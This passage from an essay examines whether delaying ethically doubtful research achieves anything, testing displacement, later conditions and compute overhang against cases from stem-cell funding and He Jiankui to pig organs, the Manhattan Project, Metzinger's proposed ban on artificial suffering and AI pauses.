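The American limits on stem-cell funding are a better test, because researchers have measured what happened to the work. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and scientists first isolated them in 1998. Isolating them usually destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on these cells for the first time, but only for cell lines that already existed. There were 21 of these, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Researchers could still use private or state money for work on new lines.

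Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the policy's effect. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and measured how much research built on them by counting the later papers that cited them, with American and foreign papers counted separately. A falling American share would prove little by itself, because science was growing quickly in other countries. So they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998, but it faced no new restriction. They used the difference between the two fields to estimate what the policy did.

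American stem-cell research fell short of the level Furman and colleagues predicted by comparison with RNA interference research, by about 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002–03 and 29 percent in 2004–07. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In this case the restriction probably caused the change. The American share of RNA interference research did not dip similarly, and the policy surprised most scientists. Some of the effect may have come from uncertainty rather than the final rules, since the drop began in 2001 and Bush, the new president, put grant applications on hold months before he announced his decision that August.

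The pattern of recovery goes against premise 2. Researchers at the top 25 American universities suffered a smaller average drop than those elsewhere (33 percent against 46 percent) and recovered almost completely after 2003. They could raise private money. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work strictly separate from federally funded research. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but not afterwards. The policy therefore favoured researchers with money and connections, and there is no sign that it favoured careless ones. If anything, those who carried on worked at the institutions most able to afford lawyers, separate laboratories and ethics committees.

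The study doesn't reveal L, because it measures American output relative to foreign output. For example, American and foreign scientists might each have published 100 papers without the policy. If the Americans instead published 60 and the others still published 100, the American total would be 60 percent of the foreign one and L would be 0. If the Americans published 75 and the others 125, the ratio would be the same, but foreigners would have replaced every lost paper and L would be 1.

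L could even exceed 1 if a restriction provokes a backlash. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, made a similar claim, that Bush's limits had increased stem-cell funding worldwide by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to act. This is hard to believe for the first few years, because the American recovery was slow. The first state research grants, from New Jersey, came only in December 2005, after the rebound had begun.

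Foreign work was not always as careful. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. Investigators found that he had faked the results and that junior members of his team had donated eggs. But Hwang had support from his own government, so American funding rules probably do not explain his conduct.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent fathers from passing it on, so the girls stood to gain very little from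 the experiment. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

He Jiankui hid the project from most of his colleagues, and Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged his ethics approval. Although this looks like research going underground, it's hard to identify a restriction that pushed it there. He had left the United States for Shenzhen in 2012, before anybody had edited a human embryo. Chinese guidelines forbade what he did but carried no criminal penalty. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to proceed without better evidence of safety and broad public agreement. Two years later, a committee of the American national academies said that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited its report in support of his plans. He seems to have thought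 that scientific opinion was shifting in his favour. His case is at least as good an argument against vague rules as against strict ones.

He also did not replace a more careful team that had stopped. In 2015, Congress used a clause in a spending law to bar the US Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of this kind, but no American group had been close to starting one.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two of CRISPR's pioneers, called for a worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos to make babies. They suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself following public notice and debate. Laboratory research could continue. Governments never turned the proposal into a treaty, so it did not bind Russia. Later that year, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos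 for couples who had inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not announce a pregnancy.

Companies became more interested in embryo editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, and Preventive, in San Francisco, set out to develop it, and Preventive announced about $30 million in funding. In May of that year, three professional and industry associations for cell and gene therapy had asked for a ten-year moratorium.

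These firms are more plausible examples of displacement than He Jiankui was. Federal law bars public funding for research that destroys embryos, which leaves private investors as the obvious source. Preventive reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and it would have had less reason to look abroad if American regulators could have considered a trial. So the restrictions probably affected who funded the firms and where they considered working. It is much less clear whether the restrictions caused the firms to exist, because editing tools had improved greatly since 2018 and some rich investors had become interested in fertility technology.

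It isn't obvious that r is high here either. When they launched, the companies described laboratory research rather than immediate attempts at pregnancy, and Preventive promised to publish its results. Investors may become impatient, but a company that has announced its plans is easier to watch than a scientist who tells almost nobody.

### Solar geoengineering

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to release a little chalk-like dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Indigenous Saami people were among the opponents. They argued that spraying particles violated their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change. The project's own advisory committee recommended waiting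 until the public had been heard, and the flight never happened. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

By then a private company, Stardust Solutions, had entered the field. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023 to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread and monitor them. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust has raised $75 million and wants to sell to governments. According to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), the company planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026. Critics such as Cornell University researcher Douglas MacMartin think Stardust is moving much too fast and complain that it hasn't been open about its materials.

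The timing fits displacement, since Stardust appeared two years after the Swedish flight was called off. But its founders came from Israeli nuclear and particle physics, not from Harvard. One of them, Yanai Yedvab, told Marcus that "it would be irresponsible not to do the work now", because governments might need the technology in ten years and find that nobody had finished developing it. That reason would have applied even if SCoPEx had flown, though investors might have been less eager if a public programme had been producing the same data. Public research also continued, and in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to the field, including money for small outdoor experiments.

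Make Sunsets, a small American company, is a much clearer example of work moving to escape a restriction. It launches weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. It launched its first balloons from Mexico in 2022 without asking permission. Mexico's government announced a ban in January 2023, and within weeks the company was launching from Nevada. L was probably close to 1, but the company released so little sulphur dioxide that the physical risk hardly changed.

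Geoengineering does support one part of premise 2. In practice, the restrictions fall hardest on people who ask permission. SCoPEx announced its plans in advance and answered to an outside committee, so its opponents knew when and where the experiment would happen and whom to contact. They would know much less about a company that keeps its plans private. International rules do little to correct this. According to IO+, a moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity covers large-scale use but doesn't explicitly forbid small commercial research.

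For small experiments, r may depend less on the particles than on what people do afterwards. A few kilograms of dust would do little harm whoever released it. But a company with $75 million from investors has a stronger financial reason than a university team to conclude that governments should buy its product. Such a company may still produce something useful to people who never want the technology used. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

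### "If we don't, someone else will"

Individual researchers often put premise 2 more personally, saying that if they refuse the work, somebody else will do it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. In terms of the test, Williams stipulated that L is 1 and r is above 1. He doubted that this settled what George should do, because he thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions and aren't just a means to the best outcome.

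Hagendorff instead disputes the factual assumption that somebody else will do the research anyway. First, studies have found that people imitate both good and bad conduct, so a scientist who abstains may lead others to abstain, while one who says that somebody else will do it anyway encourages a general lack of accountability. Second, he argues that no major breakthrough is inevitable, so researchers can honestly say only that others might do the work if they don't.

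The point about probability is right, and it means that L is often below 1, as with Rebrikov's plan. The point about imitation is weaker, because other people have to see the example and believe it. Soviet officials saw Nixon give up biological weapons and assumed he was lying. A laboratory that quietly drops a project sets no example, since nobody else knows about it.

Replacement also happened quickly in some of Hagendorff's own cases. The developers of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it soon after release, but people could still use it through other websites. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and meanwhile other organisations put similar generators online for anybody to try. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so L can be close to 1 once a working version or a clear description is public.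 Hagendorff's reply works better for research that few people know how to do, such as editing an embryo safely.

Even when someone else would certainly replace them, researchers who use this argument to justify staying also have to show that they will be more careful than their replacements. This is easy to believe about oneself but hard to live up to in a race between AI companies or states, because a careful laboratory that has to keep pace with a careless one may end up skipping the same precautions.

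L also depends on how many people stop. It is close to 1 if only one of ten laboratories pursuing the same result withdraws, but close to 0 if all ten withdraw and nobody else has the skills. So each laboratory may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but they would be wrong to tell a government that a rule binding all ten would achieve nothing.

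## Are later conditions less ethical?

Even if every laboratory stops and nobody takes over, someone may resume the work decades later. Premise 3 is that conditions will be worse by then. People who use the delay argument rarely offer evidence for this, although the argument is much weaker without it. Whether they are right depends heavily on the dates. Scientists who postponed an experiment from 1950 to 1975 could do it under better rules, but politics got worse between 2000 and 2025.

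### How protection for human subjects grew

In August 1947 an American military court at Nuremberg convicted 16 people, most of them doctors, after a trial over Nazi crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judges listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is the voluntary consent of the subject, and another lets the subject stop at any time.

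Germany already had rules of this kind. In 1931 its interior ministry issued guidelines that required consent for experiments and forbade experimenting on dying people. The guidelines were apparently never repealed during the Nazi period. A German scientist who postponed a doubtful experiment in 1931 to wait for better times would have found conditions far worse ten years later. This is one of the strongest cases for premise 3, and conditions worsened because the government changed, not because Germany lacked written rules.

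Many American doctors thought the Nuremberg Code had little to do with them. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis and about 200 men without it around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the doctors withheld it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, began to complain in 1966, but an expert panel decided in 1969 that the study should go on. In 1972 Buxtun gave the story to the Associated Press, and officials ended the study that year.

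Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which led to compulsory ethics committees at institutions that received federal money for human research. The act also set up a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 rested on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice forbids putting the burdens of research on one group while others enjoy the results. In 1991 most federal agencies that fund such research adopted a single set of regulations, the Common Rule, which they revised in 2017.

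US rules protecting research subjects still have gaps. The Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research, and separate rules cover drugs and medical devices. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw to find out whether it would affect their moods. It relied on its terms of service and did not ask them individually. Even so, research subjects in the United States are much safer in 2026 than they were in 1950.

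This improvement came about because a scandal reached the newspapers and Congress acted, not simply because time had passed. In Guatemala, Public Health Service doctors deliberately exposed more than a thousand people to sexually transmitted diseases between 1946 and 1948, partly while the Nuremberg doctors were on trial. The public learned of it only in 2010, so it led to no reform for sixty years. Waiting is therefore more likely to help if related research continues where outsiders can see it. Suppressing every questionable study might reduce the number of victims, but it would also give a society fewer occasions to improve its rules.

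### Psychedelic drugs

Psychiatrists in the 1950s gave LSD to patients with alcoholism, depression or a fear of dying, and by the mid-1960s they had treated perhaps 40,000 people. Some took great care, but Harris Isbell, who ran a federal research centre for addiction in Lexington, Kentucky, gave the drug to prisoners, most of them Black. He gave it to some of them for 77 days in a row, and he rewarded volunteers with the drugs they were addicted to. The CIA helped pay for his work, and it also gave LSD to people without telling them, under a programme called MKUltra. In November 1953 the army scientist Frank Olson fell to his death from a New York hotel window, nine days after a CIA officer put LSD in his drink.

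Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, withdrew it from most researchers in 1965 and 1966 as recreational use spread. In 1970 Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active drug in "magic" mushrooms, in the most restricted legal category. Research remained legal with special permission, but that permission and funding became very hard to get. Human studies in the United States had nearly stopped by the end of the 1970s.

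Psychedelic studies in people resumed slowly. In 1990 the psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving volunteers DMT at the University of New Mexico. A careful psilocybin study at Johns Hopkins University in 2006 did much to make the field respectable again. In 2022 researchers reported a psilocybin trial of 233 people whose depression had resisted other treatment. After three weeks, a single large dose had reduced symptoms more than a tiny dose had. The trial had safeguards with no equivalent in Isbell's experiments on prisoners. The researchers excluded people with a history of psychosis, kept trained staff beside each participant during the session, and reported that some participants in every group had suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

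Modern trials have had abuses too. In 2015, during a Canadian trial of MDMA, a related drug, the trial's own cameras recorded two therapists climbing into bed with a distressed patient and holding her down. One of them later had a sexual relationship with her. A journal retracted three papers partly because of this misconduct, but not until 2024.

The halt probably caused little of the improvement. Research on antidepressants never stopped, and researchers there adopted consent forms and ethics committees over the same decades. If psychedelic research had continued, it would have come under the same rules by about 1980. The halt prevented bad experiments in the 1970s, but another twenty-five years with almost no research added much less benefit. If the drugs work, those years also harmed patients, who went without them.

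The restrictions also failed to deal with the worst offenders. The CIA had never relied on ordinary research permits, and it took congressional investigations in the 1970s to expose what it had done. Conditions did get worse for patients whose therapists carried on illegally after 1970, with no ethics committee to supervise them.

### Pig organs

Xenotransplantation means transplanting organs or tissue from one species into another. In 1984 a surgeon in California transplanted a baboon's heart into a newborn girl, whom the press called Baby Fae. She lived for about three more weeks. Critics objected that the team had not looked for a human heart first.

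Researchers later concentrated on pigs, which breed quickly and have organs of about the right size. In 1997 virologists in Britain showed that retroviruses from pigs could infect human cells in a dish. These viruses are part of the pig's DNA, so keeping the animals clean doesn't get rid of them. HIV, also a retrovirus, had come from chimpanzees, and people feared that a transplant might start another epidemic, which would endanger members of the public who, unlike the patient, could not consent to the risk.

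The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped trials of pig tissue in October 1997, then let them resume once researchers could test for the viruses. In 1999 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a moratorium. Companies lost interest, and for more than two decades almost nobody put a whole pig organ into a living person. Some research moved abroad. While Australia had a moratorium, the Australian company Living Cell Technologies tested insulin-producing pig cells on patients in Moscow and reported no infections.

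The human immune system was another obstacle, perhaps a bigger one than viruses. It destroys an ordinary pig organ within hours, largely because of a sugar on the surface of pig cells. Scientists produced the first pigs without any of this sugar in about 2003. CRISPR then made it practical to change many genes at once, and in 2017 researchers announced live piglets in which they had disabled all 25 copies of the retrovirus.

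In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a heart from a pig with ten genetic changes into David Bennett, who was dying and could not get a human heart. He lived for two months. Doctors found a different pig virus, a cytomegalovirus, in the heart. The breeder's tests had missed it, even though people had worried about pig viruses for twenty-five years and studies in baboons had already linked this one to early transplant failure.

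Results improved after that. In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a pig with 69 genetic edits, some of which disabled retroviruses. The patient died within two months, though the hospital found no sign that the kidney was responsible. Another Boston patient, Tim Andrews, received a pig kidney in January 2025 and kept it for 271 days. That year the FDA allowed two companies to start formal trials, and the first transplants in those trials followed.

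Patients in the 2020s received better pig organs than patients in 1998 would have. Most of the improvement came from general progress in cloning and gene editing. The alarm over viruses did influence how people used those tools, since without it nobody would have had a reason to disable 25 copies of a retrovirus. The halt probably also prevented some operations around 2000 in which the organ would have failed quickly. It may not have caused many deaths, because surgeons had no good pig organs to offer then.

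Better technology has not settled all the ethical questions. Doctors want to monitor recipients for infection for the rest of their lives, which is hard to reconcile with a subject's right to leave a study at any time. Patients in 2026 may therefore have less freedom to leave than the Nuremberg judges intended.

### Democracy and rivalry between states

Political conditions give premise 3 much better support. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden scores countries from 0 to 1 on how far they combine fair elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It also found that between 2005 and 2025, the share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 to 74 percent, and the share living in countries moving towards autocracy rose from 9 to 41 percent.

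The size of the decline depends on the measure:

| How countries count towards the average | Fall from the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country equally | 10 percent since 2012 | Back to 1995 |
| By population | 30 percent since 2003 | Back to 1978 |
| By size of economy | Over 36 percent since 2000 | Lowest in over 50 years |

The last measure may matter most for expensive research, because rich countries do most of it. A single country can change the other measures a lot. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and its reclassification as an autocracy accounts for most of the rise from 50 to 74 percent. V-Dem also relies heavily on the judgement of country experts, who may all become more pessimistic at the same time. But the scores would have to be very wrong for the past twenty years to have been a period of improvement.

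Democracy and research ethics are only loosely linked. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years in a democracy, although for most of that time Alabama kept nearly all Black citizens from voting. China, which scores near the bottom of V-Dem's index, sent He Jiankui to prison. The Tuskegee study ended because an employee could talk to a reporter, who could publish the story in 1972, so the most worrying finding may be that freedom of expression got worse in 44 countries in 2025. Nord and colleagues also describe efforts to silence academics and the press in the United States.

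Rivalry between states can weaken research ethics even when the written rules are good. In February 1953 the American defence secretary, Charles Wilson, told the armed forces to follow rules modelled on the Nuremberg Code in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His memorandum was top secret, so many researchers bound by it never saw it. MKUltra began two months later, and officials justified it by pointing to what they thought the Soviet Union and China were doing to prisoners' minds.

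Rivalry is growing again. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States began restricting China's access to advanced computer chips the same year. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Some AI companies have loosened earlier safety pledges, citing their competitors. But rivals can sometimes agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in the middle of the Cold War, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

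We can't tell from this what politics will be like in 2050. In 1978 the world was about as democratic for the average person as it is now, and it became more democratic over the next twenty-five years. Somebody in 2000 who expected that trend to continue would have been wrong. A defender of the delay argument who expects the present decline to continue could easily be wrong too.

### Revealing the atomic bomb in time

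Some Manhattan Project scientists reportedly argued that the world should learn about the atomic bomb before the next war. The argument adds a deadline, the next war, to premise 3. Later accounts attribute it mainly to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb's design at Los Alamos.

The fullest account comes from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982). Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, recalled that he called a meeting in early 1945 about the effects of the "gadget" after the war. Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would object, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About twenty people attended and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was almost won.

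Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and asked whether it would be bad if they did so without knowing about the bomb. The group decided it would be. They also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, so that governments planning the peace would take account of a weapon that any capable country could eventually build.

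Wilson told this story 37 years later and was unsure of the date. He also called the group's conclusion a "rationalization". The argument he remembered was about a peace settlement, which is not quite the same as the next war.

Better evidence comes from 1945 itself. In *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech* (1945), given in November, Oppenheimer told his colleagues that developing the bomb had been inevitable. He also recalled that some people had made a political argument for it, that the world should know what was possible and that people would be unusually ready to deal with the problem because the horrors of war were so fresh. This is close to the popular version. Oppenheimer listed this argument among several motives, said he believed they were all true, and thought he had voiced each of them at some time.

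The phrase about the next war may come from Edward Teller, although people are roughly right to attribute the argument to Oppenheimer. Szilard had asked Teller to support a petition against using the bomb on Japan, and Teller refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon and thought the only hope was to abolish war. Telling the public about the bomb, he wrote, might "convince everybody that the next war would be fatal", and using it in combat might be the best way to do so. *Martian Perspectives* (2012), a historical commentary on the letter, notes that this doesn't fit the caricature of Teller as a man who simply loved bombs.

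Oppenheimer took a similar view of how to use the bomb. In June 1945, he and three other scientists on a government advisory panel wrote a letter, reprinted in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945). They wanted the first use of the bomb to improve international relations as well as save American lives. They recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work beforehand and asking how the countries might cooperate.

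The work went on even though the group missed its own deadline. Delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. According to CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether they should continue, with the notable exception of Joseph Rotblat, who left the project. This suggests that the argument about the United Nations was not what kept most of them working.

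Oppenheimer later doubted that early disclosure would have achieved much. In the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), a magazine interview, he remembered pressure to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. Niels Bohr had wanted to talk to the Soviet Union much earlier about how the weapon would change the world, but Oppenheimer thought it very doubtful that anything the Americans said to Stalin would have made a difference. The institute warns that such memories are unreliable, and by 1960 Oppenheimer knew how the Cold War had developed. But if he was right, demonstrating the bomb in April 1945 would probably not have produced a better peace either.

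The argument still has some merit, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is probably one reason. If the first bombs had appeared in 1950, two hostile powers might both have built several before anyone saw what one does to a city. But the two bombs killed well over 100,000 people, and they led to neither international control nor an end to the arms race. Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, pointed out that the German atomic attack the scientists had feared was no longer a danger. He thought using the bomb would set a precedent for others.

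The scientists at Wilson's meeting thought a delay of months mattered because of a conference that would shape the peace. Anyone who uses their argument today needs to name a similar event. The argument doesn't support the general claim that conditions get worse with time.

### Beings that might suffer

An artificial being used as a research subject could not count on the protections that people won through protest, courts and newspapers. It might be unable to complain, or nobody might believe its complaints. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) therefore called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

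Metzinger argues that nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to a machine, so nobody can estimate the risk of creating machines that suffer. Such machines could outnumber humans, and the change might be irreversible. He thinks it is unethical to take a risk of that size without being able to calculate it. He wants governments to fund research into the problem during the moratorium, which they could end early or extend depending on the findings.

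He proposed four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It can be in states that it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and can't step back from them as representations in its own mind.

If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these four, the machine could not suffer, even if it were conscious. Metzinger doesn't claim that all four together are enough to produce suffering. But if he is roughly right, a machine might be much safer to build in 2050 than today, because its designers would know what to leave out. That is a good reason to expect later conditions to be better, provided somebody does the research.

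Metzinger is much less hopeful about companies and governments. He thinks suffering might become commercially useful, because a machine that can't switch off its distress has a strong motive to learn. From 2018 to 2020 he served on a European Commission expert group on AI. He says the group removed artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought the subject would hurt their marketing. He also admits that the research he wants might create the first artificial suffering, and that a better understanding of suffering could help cruel people cause it.

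One published objection is that Metzinger is asking for a real ban on speculative grounds. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his case unsound as he formulated it and says it rests on a category error. Shoji Nagataki, who reviewed the paper, summarised its objection as a complaint that Metzinger mixes factual and speculative assumptions. The complaint is partly fair, but Metzinger says openly that artificial consciousness may never exist, and people often take precautions against dangers they can't yet measure. Critics would have to show that this danger is too unlikely to justify the drawbacks of a ban.

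The wording of the ban seems a bigger problem. It covers people who "knowingly" risk creating consciousness, but without a theory of consciousness nobody knows which research carries the risk. Depending on how strictly regulators applied it, the ban might stop much of AI research or nothing. Companies would also have a reason to avoid finding out whether their machines could be conscious, so that they could say they hadn't known.

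In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) suggested that the makers of an artificial being may owe it more than a stranger would, because it doesn't agree to exist and they choose to make it dependent on them. Their duties would be somewhat like those of parents to a child or owners to a pet. This is consistent with the argument by Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, that an organism's origin makes no difference to its moral status. Two equally sensitive creatures would matter equally, but the person who made one of them would have extra duties towards it.

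Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend that people avoid creating AI systems when it is unclear whether the systems would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Like Metzinger's moratorium, this is a reason to wait until people know more, but it doesn't set a date and would still allow systems that plainly lack moral status. Their concern is also broader than Metzinger's, because they think some artificial life might be worth protecting even if it isn't conscious, as people might want to protect microbes found on another planet.

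They give two reasons to worry about how a later society would behave, neither of which goes away by itself. Institutions change slowly and may not keep up with the technology, and manufacturers will have reasons to mislead people. A company that sells artificial companions may want customers to believe that its products have feelings, while one that sells artificial workers may design them to hide any feelings they have.

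The treatment of animals is probably the best available guide, and the evidence from it is mixed. Concern for animals has grown, and Britain now recognises octopuses and crabs as sentient in its animal welfare law. But cheap meat production has grown faster than that concern. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, and many of them live in crowded industrial farms. Software is far easier to copy than animals are to breed, so a society that treated each artificial being somewhat better could still cause more suffering in total.

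Even so, the case for waiting is stronger here than it was for pig kidneys. Patients may die while surgeons wait for a safer organ, but an artificial being that nobody has made loses nothing by the delay. People might miss out on useful products or knowledge, but those losses would have to be large to justify creating something that can suffer before anybody knows how to detect its suffering.

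## Does waiting make the next advance more sudden?

Metzinger's ban would stop one kind of AI research until 2050, while the computers that research needs kept improving. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, the first new projects might go much further than any before them. This worry is about overhang, a stock of unused inputs that builds up during a halt and could make later progress abrupt. It gives premise 3 a new form, because the world of 2050 could have better laws and calmer politics but less time to react to each advance. Overhang could also affect mirror bacteria research if biologists kept improving the enabling methods, but most of the debate concerns AI, where researchers can measure the inputs.

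### What builds up during a halt

Suppose governments ban only large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable new AI models. Hardware keeps improving, because chipmakers still have customers who run existing AI models, play video games or forecast the weather. Each new chip does more per dollar, and data centres hold more chips every year. Algorithms probably improve too, because researchers can still test ideas in small experiments, and a better method lets the same amount of computing train a stronger model.

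Money and trained people are less likely to accumulate. A company might save its training budget for the restart, but its investors might prefer to put the money into another industry. Engineers who can't train large models find other jobs, students choose other subjects, and nobody gets practice at running the largest systems.

When the halt ends, a developer can put all the accumulated improvements into one model. Without the halt, it would have released several models, each a little stronger than the last. Training such a model takes months, so the change wouldn't be immediate, though it might look that way to outsiders.

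How much builds up during a halt depends on what the rule limits. If it limits the computing used in a training run, developers can keep applying better algorithms beneath the limit. Their models improve throughout the halt, so the jump when it ends is smaller, but the halt also achieves less. If the rule limits what models can do, unused algorithms accumulate along with the chips.

### A three-year halt

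As an example, suppose large training runs stop for three years while the computing that a dollar buys grows 1.4 times a year. If algorithms stand still, the same budget buys 1.4³, or about 2.7 times, as much computing at the restart. Now suppose algorithms also improve threefold a year, so that developers need only a third as much computing as a year earlier for the same result. The budget then buys

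1.4³ × 3³ ≈ 74

times as much effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms.

The hardware rate matches the trend in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research institute Epoch AI, where the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. Epoch AI estimates faster growth since 2023, at about 49 percent a year, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. But performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

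The rate for algorithms is much less certain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the central estimate at about six, from a model in which a system's capability is

C = k ln F + b

where F is the computing used in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by 0.297 a year and k is 0.168, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Other versions of the calculation gave anything from no improvement to fiftyfold.

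A halt might itself slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the 22,000-fold improvement an earlier study had estimated over a decade appears only in large models. For small models, the improvement could be as little as twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore struggle to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They might also invent something whose full value nobody sees until the halt ends. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps small models modestly and large ones enormously. A similar invention during a halt would make the eventual jump bigger and harder to predict.

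| Hardware gain a year | Algorithmic gain a year | Effective computing for the same budget after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | None | 2.7 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.35 times | 7 times |
| 1.49 times | 2 times | 26 times |
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 74 times |
| 1.49 times | 6 times | 715 times |

The jump in capability would be smaller than these numbers make it sound. In the formula above, each doubling of computing adds the same amount to capability, so a 74-fold increase adds a little over four times as much as a 2.7-fold increase.

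Progress without a halt is also very fast. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computing grows fifteenfold a year, and a 74-fold increase takes about nineteen months. After a three-year halt, people would get those nineteen months' worth of progress in one step. Without the halt, effective computing would have grown more than 3,000-fold over those three years.

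Most of that difference comes from spending. Better chips explain only a factor of 1.4 in the fivefold yearly growth. The remaining factor of 3.6, which compounds to about 46 over three years, comes mainly from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Developers could catch up completely if investors waited and then spent as much as they would have been spending by that date, but if the investors had left, the jump would be much closer to the figures in the table.

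### Why a jump could be dangerous

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed an AI pause partly because of overhang. She argued that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they need to test it and fix its faults. When progress is gradual, they can use well-tested models to help examine a successor that is only slightly stronger. After a jump, they would face a much stronger system with less relevant experience and less time to step in. Belrose thought that sudden jumps accounted for almost all of the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

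She also expected the halt to do harm while it lasted, because safety researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. This is a loss, but they would also get three years with one generation of models instead of a few months. Whether the extra time makes up for a 74-fold jump depends on how well their findings carry over to stronger models, which nobody knows.

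Toby Ord described a similar danger in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview. Societies had muskets before machine guns and slow cars before fast ones, so they could learn from smaller harms. Ord worried about AI that speeds up its own development and packs five years of progress into one, skipping the harms that might have taught people to be careful. He supports a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), so he and Belrose share a fear of sudden progress but disagree about whether a halt would cause or prevent it.

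Restrictions could also make a shock more sudden even if no chips pile up. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nonproliferation, or keeping a technology in few hands, makes shocks "much more sudden". If only a few organisations have a powerful system, everyone else gets little practice at defending against it before it leaks or somebody copies it.

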